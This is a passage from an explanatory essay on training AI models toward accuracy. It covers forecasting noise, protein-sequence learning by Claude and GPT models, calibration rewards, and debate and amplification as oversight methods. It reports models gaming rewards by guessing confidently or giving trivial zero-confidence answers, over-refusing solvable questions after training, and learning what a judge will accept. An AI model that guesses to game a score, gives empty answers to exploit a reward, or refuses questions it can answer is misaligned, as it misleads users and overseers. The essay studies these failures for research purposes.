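Even with 340 questions, the better forecaster's measured lead would be less than two standard errors about half of the time. With 100 questions, the worse forecaster would be ahead about 12% of the time. Smaller differences take many more questions to detect. If the second forecaster said 0.65 instead of 0.6, it would take about 1,340 questions to have the same chance of a lead of two standard errors.

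The gap in the spring Metaculus tournament has the same problem. If the professionals' true lead was 1.25 points, and scores varied as much as they did on the 99 shared questions, a test would need more than 800 questions to put that lead two standard errors from zero. Rankings in shorter contests are even less reliable. The Metaculus Cup, open to people and bots, has about fifty questions a season. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that partway through the summer 2026 cup, only two of the people and two of the AI systems from the spring top ten were in the top ten again.

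Luck also slows training. If a model gives forecasts of 60% and 70% for an event whose true probability is 70%, the worse forecast earns the higher reward 30% of the time, and GRPO then strengthens the reasoning that led to it. Comparing forecasts of the same event doesn't remove this noise, because one outcome decides the reward for all of them. AlphaFold's training had much less noise, because a more accurate predicted structure is always closer to a good measurement.

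## Can language models learn from biological data instead of human writing?

Some language models have evidently learned from biological data as well as from human writing. The newest Claude models predict the next amino acid in obscure proteins far better than chance, although hardly anyone has written about those proteins. It is less clear whether this knowledge makes the models' statements in English more accurate.

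Training on forecasts is limited by a shortage of questions, but biological data is plentiful. Billions of protein sequences are known, and each is a string of letters, one per amino acid, so a language model can train on them as it does on text. Like Brahe's measurements, the sequences are observations of nature rather than human writing. Evolution has removed most versions of a protein that didn't work, so a network that predicts the next letter well has to learn something about which proteins work, even where no biologist has described it.

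*Protein language models* train on such sequences. According to *AI for Biologists* (2026), their training data doesn't describe the chemistry of amino acids, but their internal representations group amino acids by electric charge and by how strongly they avoid water. The probabilities these models assign also help predict which mutations a protein tolerates, even though the models weren't trained on measurements of mutations.

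### Predicting the next amino acid

In *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale*, Tu (2026) asked whether general language models had learned from sequence databases or only from what people write about proteins. Famous proteins can't settle this because their sequences also appear in many papers. Tu therefore chose 668 proteins from bacteria and archaea, another group of single-celled organisms. The proteins came from 167 families, each with no known function, no measured structure and at most three papers about it.

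Tu cut each protein sequence at five points and gave the model the part before the cut. The model wrote the next ten amino acids, and Tu scored only the first. Tu then repeated the test with the same protein's amino acids in random order. A model that knows only which amino acids are common would do equally well on both versions. Mungall and Joachimiak (2026), in *General-purpose language models are neurosymbolic reasoners able to annotate proteins from sequence*, found that simple rules, such as repeating the last amino acid, were right 7 to 10% of the time on both real and shuffled sequences.

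Claude Fable 5.2 was right 54% of the time on real proteins and 9% on shuffled ones. The difference shows how much a model has learned about the order of the letters.

| Model | Type | Real minus shuffled accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | General | 45.1 |
| ProGen3-3B | Protein only | 32.5 |
| ProtGPT3-10B | Protein only | 27.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | General | 27.4 |
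| Claude Fable 5.1 | General | 14.9 |
| ESM-2 650M | Protein only | 7.0 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | General | 1.1 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | General | 0.9 |

ESM-2 reached 34.6 when given the letters on both sides of a gap, as it normally is. Fable 5.2 did better with the letters from only one side.

The skill first appeared in Claude Opus 4.7 and improved in later versions, while no model from OpenAI or Google, and none of the seven open models, scored above 3 points. Tu concludes that Anthropic trained its recent models on large numbers of protein sequences. The Claude models also did better on families with more known members, as a protein language model does, and they could predict proteins from families with no papers. This is strong indirect evidence of such training, although Mungall and Joachimiak had no information about how the models were trained and draw no conclusion about it.

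A high score could partly reflect memory, because the 668 sequences, or those of related proteins, may have been in the training data. Tu excluded proteins with relatives at least 90% identical, but copying a relative that shares 60% of the amino acids would still give the right answer about 60% of the time. Tu and Leo Tianlai Chen therefore tested 56 proteins that first became public in August 2026, after the models' training data ended. None had an earlier relative sharing half or more of its amino acids. The latest Claude models still predicted these proteins, so they weren't reproducing memorized sequences, though they may have drawn on more distant relatives.

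The size of the effect depends on how the model is run. When Mungall and Joachimiak repeated part of the test, Fable 5.2 got 25% right at a low reasoning setting and 41% at a high one, compared with 59% in Tu's results for the same questions. They suspect that random sampling and extra text in their prompts lowered the scores. Even so, Fable 5.2 scored 18 to 29 points higher on real sequences than on shuffled ones.

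### Protein design with and without specialised tools

A language model can also do well on protein tasks by running other people's software. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had designed proteins to attach to 15 chosen targets, and laboratory tests found working ones for 14. Horsman (2026), in *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point*, explains that Claude used specialised models such as RFdiffusion3 and ProteinMPNN. Its prompt of about 30,000 tokens, or pieces of words, described how experts run such a project. Wilke (2026), in *Anthropic has not solved the peptide-binder design problem*, attributes most of the success to ESMFold2, a specialised model that scored the designs. The prompt had also specified the use of ESMFold2. The campaign shows that Claude can carry out an expert procedure, but it is little evidence of what Claude had learned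 from biological data.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026) comes closer to testing a model's own knowledge. GPT-6.2 received the three-dimensional structures of five target proteins and used reasoning and ordinary code to design the shapes of small proteins to attach to them. For one target, it proposed how the two proteins might fit together, then wrote a program to explore shapes and amino acids that would support that fit, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026). Specialised models then supplied the amino acid sequences and selected which candidates to test.

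The company Onava made and tested 322 of the designs, and 35 of them, or 10.9%, attached to their targets. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, reported 19%, but the comparison is rough because these were separate experiments. Success also varied widely between targets. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026) reports 18 successes for one target and one for another.

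In a second experiment, the model wrote new sequences for parts of existing antibodies. Of 182 redesigned sets of loops from small antibodies, 128 (70%) attached to the target, as did 179 of 272 redesigned fragments of therapeutic antibodies (66%). These rates are much higher than in the first experiment, but the model started from proteins that already worked. Attaching to the target is only a first step towards a drug, which must also be stable, safe and effective.

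OpenAI also tested designs by computer. On MotifBench, which asks for a protein built around a given structural feature, 43.7% of an unreleased internal model's designs met the criteria, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. However, OpenAI's *accelerating life sciences research with retro biosciences*, an earlier report on a GPT model the company had trained on protein data, cautions that computer-only tests are often of limited value because success on them may not carry over to practical use.

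These results seem surprising given Tu's finding that GPT-6.2 showed almost no ability to predict the next amino acid. A possible explanation is that the model relies mostly on science that people have written down. oaoage reports that its reasoning and code draw on mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. If so, OpenAI's laboratory results show that a model can apply human knowledge to make new proteins, but not that it can find regularities that people had missed. However, Tu's test is narrow, and GPT-6.2 may have learned from biological data in ways that the test doesn't measure.

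### Recall and generalisation in protein folding

Predicting the next letter doesn't require a model to have learned a protein's shape. In Dream-Folding-Bench, Zheng gave 12 coding agents (language models that write and run programs) limited time to predict the protein structures from CASP16 without help from other neural networks. Fable 5.2 did best, averaging a GDT_TS of 56.9 out of 100 when it could search databases of sequences and structures, and 24.1 when it couldn't. A score near 24 usually means the overall predicted shape is wrong.

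Much of the agents' success with databases came from finding similar proteins. They scored nearly as well as AlphaFold 3 when the databases contained a close match, but less than half as well when a search found none.

The agents also lacked a good way to tell whether an attempt had worked. Rosetta, a long-established protein-modelling program, and a traditional formula for the forces between atoms can both score a proposed structure. When an agent had made two attempts, these scores identified the better one only slightly more often than chance. An agent working on a new protein could neither improve on its first guess by search, as AlphaGo Zero could, nor estimate its own errors, as AlphaFold had learned to do from measured structures. Zheng nevertheless views the results favourably and argues that researchers had greatly underestimated what coding agents can do.

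Ouyang's *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning* (2026) attributes such successes to memory. Ouyang tested whether Claude Mythos 5.1 could fold a protein as a human expert could, and checked its written reasoning for signs that it had memorised the answer. A model that recognises a famous protein can give its structure without being able to work out the structure of a new one, so such successes may not show that general models are replacing specialised ones.

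But "recall" can mean several things. A model might recite a stored answer, adapt what it knows about related proteins, or work out the shape from physics alone. Tu's check on new proteins is good evidence that the model isn't simply reciting when it predicts sequences. Zheng's results suggest that current agents are poor at working out shapes without related proteins to copy. Using related proteins isn't necessarily a failure to generalise, because AlphaFold depends on them too and still predicts structures no one had measured.

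Accuracy alone often can't separate these cases. *Molecular Déjà Vu* (2026) looks for a more specific sign of memory, which is answers that reproduce a published number exactly. It tests 22 leading models on 12 sets of measurements of molecular properties. Suppose a paper gives a value of 2.47, with a typical measurement error of 0.3. A good prediction should be close to 2.47, but it would match the last digit only by chance. If a model's answers repeatedly match published values to the last digit, the model is probably retrieving them.

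### Predicting the results of experiments

General models can predict some laboratory results without a measurement to look up. Mungall and Joachimiak describe PG-LLM, a test in which a model gets a protein's sequence and a description of an experiment, then ranks altered versions of the protein by how well they will do in that experiment. The test covers 276 sets of measurements, 59 of them from recent studies. The best of 13 general models beat most specialised predictors that use only the sequence, but not the best specialised predictor overall.

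BrainBench, a test that Xiaoliang Luo and colleagues published in 2024, showed something similar for neuroscience. Each pair of research abstracts contained a real one and a version with altered results. Language models picked the real one about 81% of the time, compared with 63% for human experts. But these models had learned from text, so they were mostly finding patterns in what scientists had reported. Luo and colleagues also counted whichever abstract a model gave the higher probability as its choice, rather than asking it which result was more likely. A model that assigns the right probabilities may still answer a question wrongly, as in Cunningham's example of Venus.

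### What the models say about a protein

Mungall and Joachimiak tested models' statements more directly by asking the models to describe proteins from their sequences. One task used kinases, enzymes that attach phosphate groups to other molecules. Most kinases need the amino acid aspartate at one position to work. Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Neon called all 20 active kinases in the test active, but called none of them active when the researchers changed that one amino acid.

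A model might get this right by distrusting any altered sequence, so the researchers also gave the two Claude models proteins with a similar change at an unimportant position. Fable 5.2 called all 58 of these active, but only 3 of the 58 proteins changed at a position important to the enzyme's function. Opus 5.5 called 58 and 8 active, respectively. The models' answers therefore depended on which position had changed. But nobody measured whether the altered proteins worked, and losing an important amino acid doesn't always stop an enzyme from working.

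This also doesn't show that the models were using knowledge from raw sequences. Biologists have written extensively about which parts of a kinase matter, so a model could have learned the rule from text and then checked the sequence against it. Neon's results suggest that this may be enough. It predicted the next amino acid no better in real proteins than in shuffled ones, but it identified the changed position in 47 of 60 altered enzymes, the same number as Opus 5.5, which could predict real sequences better. This is weak evidence that the two abilities are separate, because the researchers ran Neon's prediction test only at its low reasoning setting.

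The models' predictions about structure and their statements about function didn't always improve together either. Another Claude model judged that Fable 5.2 named the function correctly for 5 of 12 proteins with no close match among earlier structures, and partly correctly for 2 more. For the kinase part of one protein, Fable 5.2 correctly predicted 18 of 19 contacts between distant amino acids and named the function. For another protein, it correctly predicted only 2 of 19 contacts but still named the function, possibly because a preprint had already described that protein's family. Fable 5.2 stated its wrong answers as confidently as its correct ones.

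Some model answers followed human records even where experimental evidence conflicted with them. Swiss-Prot, an expert-curated database, names two plant proteins as inactive kinases, although a published laboratory test found that both could attach phosphate to themselves. Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Neon called both inactive. In most of their answers about proteins that Swiss-Prot names inactive, the models gave a protein name that already contained "inactive" or "pseudokinase", so they had probably recalled the label.

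In another case, the models seem to have been more accurate than the database UniProt, which places the key aspartate of a bacterial enzyme called YrfG at position 9. All three models placed it at position 16. The researchers lined up YrfG with related enzymes, and in all seven for which experiments support a location, the key aspartate matched position 16. In predicted structures, position 16 was also close to the magnesium ion that the enzyme uses, while position 9 was far away. The models were very probably right, but no one has tested either position in YrfG. The models could have found the answer from patterns in sequences or from what biologists have written about YrfG's relatives.

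Researchers could separate those explanations by testing a model on many mutations whose effects a laboratory has measured. For each mutation, they would record the probability the model assigns to the mutated sequence and its answer in English when asked whether the mutation does damage. If the probabilities matched the measurements better than the answers did, the model would contain information about proteins that its answers leave out. Repeating the test before and after training on raw sequences would show whether that training also improved the answers. Neither Tu nor Mungall and Joachimiak ran such a test, so their results don't show whether learning from biological data leads a model to make truer statements. A gap between the probabilities and the answers would not be surprising, because models often fail to state even ordinary facts that they have stored. *Frontier models can recover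 up to 65% of facts* (Dickson, 2026) describes a study in which GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98% of the facts tested but failed to recall about a third without extra reasoning.

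## Does accuracy learned on checkable questions carry over to other questions?

Some of it carries over. In experiments with language models, training on one set of checkable questions has usually added little to a model's knowledge of unrelated facts, but it has changed how readily the model guesses on quite different questions and how accurately it states its confidence. These changes can be good or bad, depending on the reward.

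Nobody will ever score most of what a language model says. Developers can train a model on sums, code, past events and trivia, but users also ask why a war began or whether a business plan makes sense. The third premise of the argument from precedent requires a training signal, or a substitute for one, for factual claims in general. One possible substitute is accuracy that carries over from the questions that can be scored.

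### Knowledge, methods and confidence

A model trained on checkable questions could carry knowledge over to other questions. For example, questions about acids could teach it chemistry that also applies to soap. It could also carry over methods of inquiry, such as breaking a problem into steps and checking the result, or the habit of stating its confidence accurately.

Knowledge helps with new questions only where the facts are connected. Someone who has memorised a thousand people's birthdays still can't work out anyone else's. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that pretraining tends to produce errors about such arbitrary facts even when the training text contains no mistakes. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, they expect the pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Training on other questions can't supply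 the missing dates, so the most truthful answer is "I don't know".

There is some evidence that methods carry over further than facts. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 15,000 maths problems, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. They then tested it on maths and other subjects.

| Test | Right before training | Right after training |
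|---|---|---|
| Maths, average of three sets | 56.1% | 72.9% |
| HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs | 39.7% | 49.7% |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 39.5% | 50.0% |
| TriviaQA, general trivia | 57.8% | 58.3% |
| SimpleQA, obscure facts | 13.5% | 15.2% |

The model improved most on questions that required reasoning and hardly at all on recall questions. However, it had only been pretrained before this, so part of the gain may have come from learning to finish an answer in the requested format.

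Bad habits can carry over too. In another version of the experiment, the maths-trained model often worked out the right answer to a question outside maths and then wrote a seemingly random number instead. When Damani and colleagues added an instruction not to do this, the model's average accuracy outside maths rose from 43.8% to 49.8%.

### Why guessing pays

Suppose a model's best answer to a question has a 30% chance of being right. If a right answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0, the expected score for answering is

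0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3.

Saying "I don't know" earns 0, so the model should guess. It should guess even if the chance is only 1%. If a wrong answer costs 1 point, the expected score becomes

0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.4,

and the model does better by admitting that it doesn't know.

If a wrong answer loses c points and the chance of being right is p, answering earns p − c(1 − p) points on average, which is above 0 only when p is greater than c/(1 + c). Answering is therefore worthwhile above 50% confidence when the penalty is 1, and above 90% when the penalty is 9.

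Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing partly because the tests developers compete on reward it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave at most partial credit. Letting a model search the web doesn't remove the incentive, because a guess can still earn points when the search finds nothing useful. They propose stating a confidence threshold in each question, for example by telling the model to answer only if it is more than 90% confident because a mistake loses 9 points. One model could then do well at every threshold if it could judge its own chance of being right.

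### When training makes models guess more

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested what happens when training rewards only right answers. They trained four open models on about 40,000 competition maths problems, then gave them problems that can't be answered. In one, the task is to find the number erased from a set of consecutive positive integers, given that the remaining numbers average 35 7/17. The original problem included the fact that the integers start at 1, and the answer can't be determined without it. A model with the ordinary training assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

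Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to answer 30% of a separate set of 600 unanswerable word problems. Afterwards it declined 8%, and the other three models declined 1% or less.

Shi and colleagues then replaced a tenth of the training problems with unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned a reward. With this change, Qwen2.5-7B declined 81% of the word problems, up from 1%. It also declined 94%, instead of 1%, of 1,032 unanswerable questions outside maths, such as where all the aliens are. Accuracy on ordinary maths fell, usually by no more than 5 points but by as much as 10 on one small test.

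The 94% is less impressive than it looks because Shi and colleagues didn't test whether the model also declined factual questions it could have answered. It may partly have learned to refuse anything that didn't look like a solvable maths problem. The training labels were also imperfect. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote the unanswerable problems, and two of the researchers checked a sample and found that about 13% did not meet the requirements.

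In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured right and wrong answers as well as refusals. They trained each model on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with one of two rewards. The first gave +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know". The second gave +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for "I don't know", as in the example with a penalty. The table shows Llama 3.1 8B's average results when it answered three other sets of factual questions from memory (Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue).

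| Training on CRAG | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | 56% | 15% |
| "I don't know" scored as an error | 35% | 65% | 0% |
| "I don't know" scored as 0 | 28% | 22% | 50% |

Under the first reward, the model stopped answering "I don't know" altogether, and it gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Under the second, it gave far fewer wrong answers than the untrained model and almost as many right ones. Which result is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. A developer who cares only about ranking high on a leaderboard that counts right answers would choose the first reward.

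Developers can also adjust how cautious a model becomes by changing the reward for "I don't know". In tests on CRAG with retrieved documents, Wei and colleagues tried rewards of −0.5, 0 and +0.5, which should make guessing worthwhile above 25%, 50% and 75% confidence respectively. With each increase in the reward, the model declined more questions (15%, 24%, then 34%) and gave fewer wrong answers (27%, 19%, then 16%).

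Training a model to admit ignorance on one kind of question can make it decline other questions that it could answer. R-Tuning, which uses imitation instead of reinforcement learning, trains a model to write "I don't know" for questions that it got wrong in all of 256 attempts. After this training on factual questions, a model declined 91% of a set of grade-school maths problems, although it had solved 83% of them before. With the second of Wei and colleagues' rewards, the model solved 85% and declined 3%. The difference may be because reinforcement learning keeps testing what the model can do as it improves, while R-Tuning decides at the start which questions the model should decline.

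### Rewarding accurate confidence

"I don't know" is a crude signal, because it doesn't distinguish an answer with a 45% chance of being right from one with a 5% chance. Damani and colleagues therefore had their model give an answer and a confidence q, and rewarded both:

reward = a − (q − a)²,

where a is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer given with 80% confidence earns 1 − 0.04 = 0.96, and a wrong one earns −0.64. If the answer's true chance of being right is p, the best confidence to state is p, since the squared term is the Brier score. The expected reward is then

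p − p(1 − p) = p²,

which rises with p. The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and being accurate about its chances.

The reward has to include both correctness and calibration. When Damani and colleagues rewarded calibration alone, the model learned to give empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, which made it perfectly calibrated but never right. The log score works well for forecasting a fixed event, but it can cause the same problem when the model chooses its own answer. If the log score is added to the 1 point for a right answer, an honest answer with a 30% chance of being right gets an expected reward of 0.3 − 0.61 = −0.31, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence gets 0. In a toy guessing game, a model trained this way almost always gave an invalid answer, though the same reward did not have this effect on HotpotQA.

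In the main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, some with the relevant paragraphs removed. They tested it on HotpotQA and six other datasets covering trivia, obscure facts, common sense, science and maths. A lower calibration error is better.

| Reward | Right on HotpotQA | Right on other sets | Calibration error on HotpotQA | Calibration error on other sets |
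|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 39.7% | 53.3% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Right answers only | 63.0% | 53.9% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Right answers and confidence | 62.1% | 56.2% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

Both rewards greatly improved accuracy on HotpotQA, but neither improved it much on the other datasets. With a reward for right answers only, the model claimed near-certainty about almost everything, and its calibration on those other datasets got worse. The confidence reward cut calibration error on them by about half.

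That improvement is partly misleading, because a model with the same accuracy that always gave 60% confidence would have had a calibration error of about 0.23 on the six other sets, almost as low as the trained model's 0.21. The individual results also suggest that the trained model's confidence stayed too close to the middle. It got 91% of the common-sense questions right but had a calibration error of 0.30, which must be mostly underconfidence. On the obscure facts of SimpleQA, it got 12% right and had an error of 0.34, mostly from overconfidence. The model trained on right answers alone had a much lower error on the common-sense questions, 0.09, but only because it expressed certainty about everything and the questions were easy for it.

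Still, the model had become somewhat better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones on questions outside HotpotQA. Given one right answer and one wrong answer from the same set, it was more confident in the right one about 68% of the time on average, compared with 50%, or chance, for the model trained only on right answers. The figure was lowest, at 55%, on graduate-level science questions, which were among the hardest.

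Training on forecasting questions can have a similar effect. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B on about 52,000 questions that a program had written from news articles and 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. The answer to most of the news questions was a person's name or a place. The model's calibration then improved on SimpleQA, GPQA and MMLU-Pro (a test of academic subjects), none of which involve predicting events.

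The choice of reward mattered here too. When the model was rewarded only for right forecasts, its confidence scored worse than if it had always said 0%. Under Damani and colleagues' reward, it answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. An answer with a 10% chance of being right (p = 0.1) gets only p² = 0.01 on average under that reward, so guessing added little to the model's reward. Chandak and colleagues added another point for being right, which raises the average to 0.11, and the share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%.

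In the same experiments, however, skill transferred poorly between two ways of asking about the future. Training on 20,000 yes-or-no questions from a prediction market barely improved a model's answers to open-ended questions, and training only on open-ended questions didn't improve its answers to yes-or-no ones. The probability that something will happen and the probability that it won't should add up to 100%, but the final model, which had trained on both kinds of question, became worse at following this rule. On one measure, training reduced inconsistencies by 15% across ten kinds of check, but made this kind 46% worse. It would be odd for a model that had learned a general skill of judging probabilities to get worse at such a simple rule.

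### How often leading models guess

The experiments above used small models. For the strongest models, the best public evidence on guessing comes from AA-Omniscience, a test by the firm Artificial Analysis of factual recall in areas such as law, health and software engineering. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines a model's "hallucination rate" as its number of wrong answers divided by its total number of wrong answers, partial answers and refusals.

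In October and November 2026, the firm reported rates of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, both at maximum effort. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a rate of 11% at high effort, and Gemini 4 Argon had 4%. Strong models therefore differ widely in how they respond when they lack an answer. The effort setting also matters, since Carbon's rate was 4% at medium effort. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had a rate of 8%, so a model can often decline to answer questions it would get wrong even if it has little knowledge.

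A model with a low hallucination rate can still give many false answers, because the rate is calculated only from the questions it didn't get right. The test's main score is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly, with refusals counting as zero. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score, 67, and answered 79% of the questions correctly. That implies that it answered about 12% wrongly, more than half of the 21% it didn't get right. A model that knew only 10% of the answers and had a hallucination rate of 20% would guess much less readily than Fable but would answer more questions wrongly, 18%.

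Scores have risen quickly. When the test came out in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that the best models scored only slightly above 0. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that Gemini 3 Pro then took the lead with 13, and that only four of 40 models scored above 0. Fable's score of 67 is from a revised version that leaves out the questions that had become too easy. But the score combines knowledge with willingness to admit ignorance, and Gemini 3 Pro's lead came mainly from knowledge.

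These results also don't show what causes the differences between models. One company may just penalise errors more heavily in training than another, as the experiments with CRAG suggest. And not every wrong answer is a guess, because a model may have good reason to be confident in something false.

### Will the gap close?

On an optimistic view, truthfulness will generalise as models improve. A model trained on enough subjects might more easily learn one general way of estimating whether it is right than a separate method for each subject. There are signs that models already have something like this. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier findings that a model's internal activity contains information about whether its answers are accurate. Damani and colleagues suggest that their model's confidence estimates carried over partly because they could draw on the same internal representations the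 model used to find answers. If so, training on checkable questions would only need to connect that information to the model's output, and the connection might also work on questions that nobody can score.

The damage was smaller in a newer model, Qwen3-8B. After training on right answers alone, its calibration error on other subjects rose only from 0.28 to 0.29. With the confidence reward, the error fell to 0.17.

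In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they see a "growing chasm" between its performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones.

Both views can be right, because skill can carry over to other questions while growing faster on checkable ones. In the experiment with maths training, accuracy rose by 17 points on maths and by about 5 on the other subjects, so the lead in maths grew from 8 points to 20. AI's recent proofs of famous conjectures, many of them checked by computer, also fit this pattern. They show how far models can get where a program can verify every step, but not how far they will get elsewhere.

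A harder problem is that every test of transfer described here had an answer key, so SimpleQA, GPQA and the rest measure only whether a habit carries over from one checkable subject to another. Chandak and colleagues left out long written forecasts because it is unclear how to grade them. Researchers could get somewhat closer to testing transfer to uncheckable questions by using questions that only a few specialists can judge, or whose answers will arrive years later. But for a question such as why a war began, they would first have to decide what it means for an answer given with 70% confidence to be right.

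Another reason to expect confidence learned on quizzes to fail elsewhere is that it may depend on agreement among sources. On ordinary factual questions, an answer that many sources repeat is usually correct, so a model can score well by being confident whenever its sources agree. When those sources have all copied the same mistake, as with the superstition about broken mirrors, this habit makes the model confident in a falsehood. An answer key can correct this on the questions it covers. On other questions, the model would have to learn when agreement is good evidence, and none of these experiments tested that.

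## Can debate, AI judges or consistency checks replace an observed outcome?

Debate, AI judges and consistency checks can each expose some errors, but none fully replaces an observed outcome. A model trained on them for long tends to learn what a judge will accept, or to repeat the answer it already favoured. The third premise of the argument from precedent allows a substitute training signal for claims that no game result, measurement or later event will settle, and these methods are the main candidates.

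### Amplification and AlphaGo Zero

Christiano (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, proposed a training method modeled on AlphaGo Zero's. In Go, tree search improves on the network's move probabilities, and the network then learns to match the search. In amplification, a person with many copies of a model takes the place of the search. The person uses the copies to answer a harder question than the person or a single copy could answer alone, and the model learns to give the same answer without help. The improved model then helps with the next round of questions.

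To judge whether a medical trial shows that a drug works, a person could ask one copy of a model whether the two groups of patients were similar at the start, ask another whether many patients dropped out, have a third check the arithmetic, and then combine the answers. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) showed that a model could learn complex algorithmic tasks in this way, and notes that the method "uses no external reward function".

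AlphaGo Zero had an external signal, z, the result of the finished game. A loss set z to −1 even if the network had predicted a certain win. *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor* (AlexMennen, 2018) explains how this corrects the network when it overrates a bad position. The search steers towards that position, the play that follows goes worse than the network predicted, and training lowers the network's estimate of the position. In amplification, the human overseer has to catch such mistakes.

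That can be difficult even when the copies are individually reliable. If an answer depends on 20 parts, and the copies get each part right 95% of the time, all 20 are right only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰), assuming independent errors. If the person misses a mistake, the model learns the wrong answer, and its copies use that answer in the next round.

A commenter on Christiano's post raised much the same objection, that a game of Go eventually has a winner. A reply agreed that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" and more likely to be stable. The best defence of amplification is that large questions eventually break down into small ones that a person can answer without any model. Those answers partly replace z, the game's result in AlphaGo Zero, but they come from human judgement. Splitting up a question won't remove a false belief that the person holds, such as that broken mirrors bring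 bad luck.

### Debate as a game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training two models to debate each other. The models answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Because one model wins only if the other loses, both can learn by self-play. Irving and colleagues describe AlphaZero as a debate in which the rules of Go replace the human judge. A novice can't tell whether a Go move is good, but can watch two strong players finish the game and count the score.

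Their proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They illustrate it with prime numbers. Suppose a debater, Alice, gives a false count of the primes below a million. The judge can't count them all, but can test whether one number is prime. Alice must also give a count for each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of those counts is wrong too, and her opponent, Bob, says which. They split that half again, and after about 20 rounds only one number is left for the judge to test.

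Irving and colleagues prove that, with perfect play, debates like this let a judge who can only make quick checks settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. They call the result an analogy, because people aren't reliable algorithms and trained models don't play perfectly.

Many real arguments also don't divide so neatly. An argument about why a war began may have a flaw that the opposing debater can't locate, so failing to refute the argument doesn't prove it right. Researchers call such arguments obfuscated. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) leaves open whether obfuscated arguments will be an obstacle on harder questions.

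In 2018, Irving and colleagues tested debate on images of handwritten digits. The judge, a small image classifier, saw only six pixels of each image. It was right far more often when two debaters chose the pixels, one of them arguing for a wrong digit, than when the pixels were random. The debaters couldn't change the pixels they revealed. Irving and colleagues say debate needs evidence of this kind, because nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the coin stays hidden.

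### Does debate help judges find the truth?

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest of the main experiments, in which Claude Opus 4.5 debated itself about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. Judges chose between a true and a false statement before and after reading a debate. The table compares the results with those of a 2024 Anthropic study, described in Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, and those of the experiment on digits.

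| Experiment | Judge | Right without debate | Right with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues, 2026 | People | 41% | 58% |
| | GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% |
| | Gemma-3-4B | 72% | 48% |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Language models without access to the story | 54% | 76% |
| Irving and colleagues, 2018 | Image classifier | 59% | 89% |

In the two older experiments, which had large gains, the debaters had information that the judge lacked. In the Anthropic study, the debaters had read extracts from a story and argued about what happened in it, and some judges could see verified quotations. Debate helps less reliably when judges have the same information as the debaters. Carro and colleagues cite a 2024 Google DeepMind study in which judges who saw a debate in that situation did not consistently do better than judges who answered the questions directly.

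The result for people is weaker than it looks, because the group that read debates happened to start well below the 50% expected from guessing. With about 100 people in each condition, the typical chance error is about 5 points, so 58% isn't clearly better than guessing. The comparison group, who questioned a single model arguing for an assigned answer, went from 51% to 49%, which supports debate only modestly. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, did better, raising accuracy from 46% to 65%.

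Carro and colleagues also had panels of AI judges read a debate and then discuss it. They told some judges to start with a true belief about the topic and others to start with a false one. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, outnumbered judges who were right gave up their answer 16.5% of the time, while outnumbered judges who were wrong corrected theirs only 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. A panel of copies is a poor check, perhaps because the copies share weaknesses.

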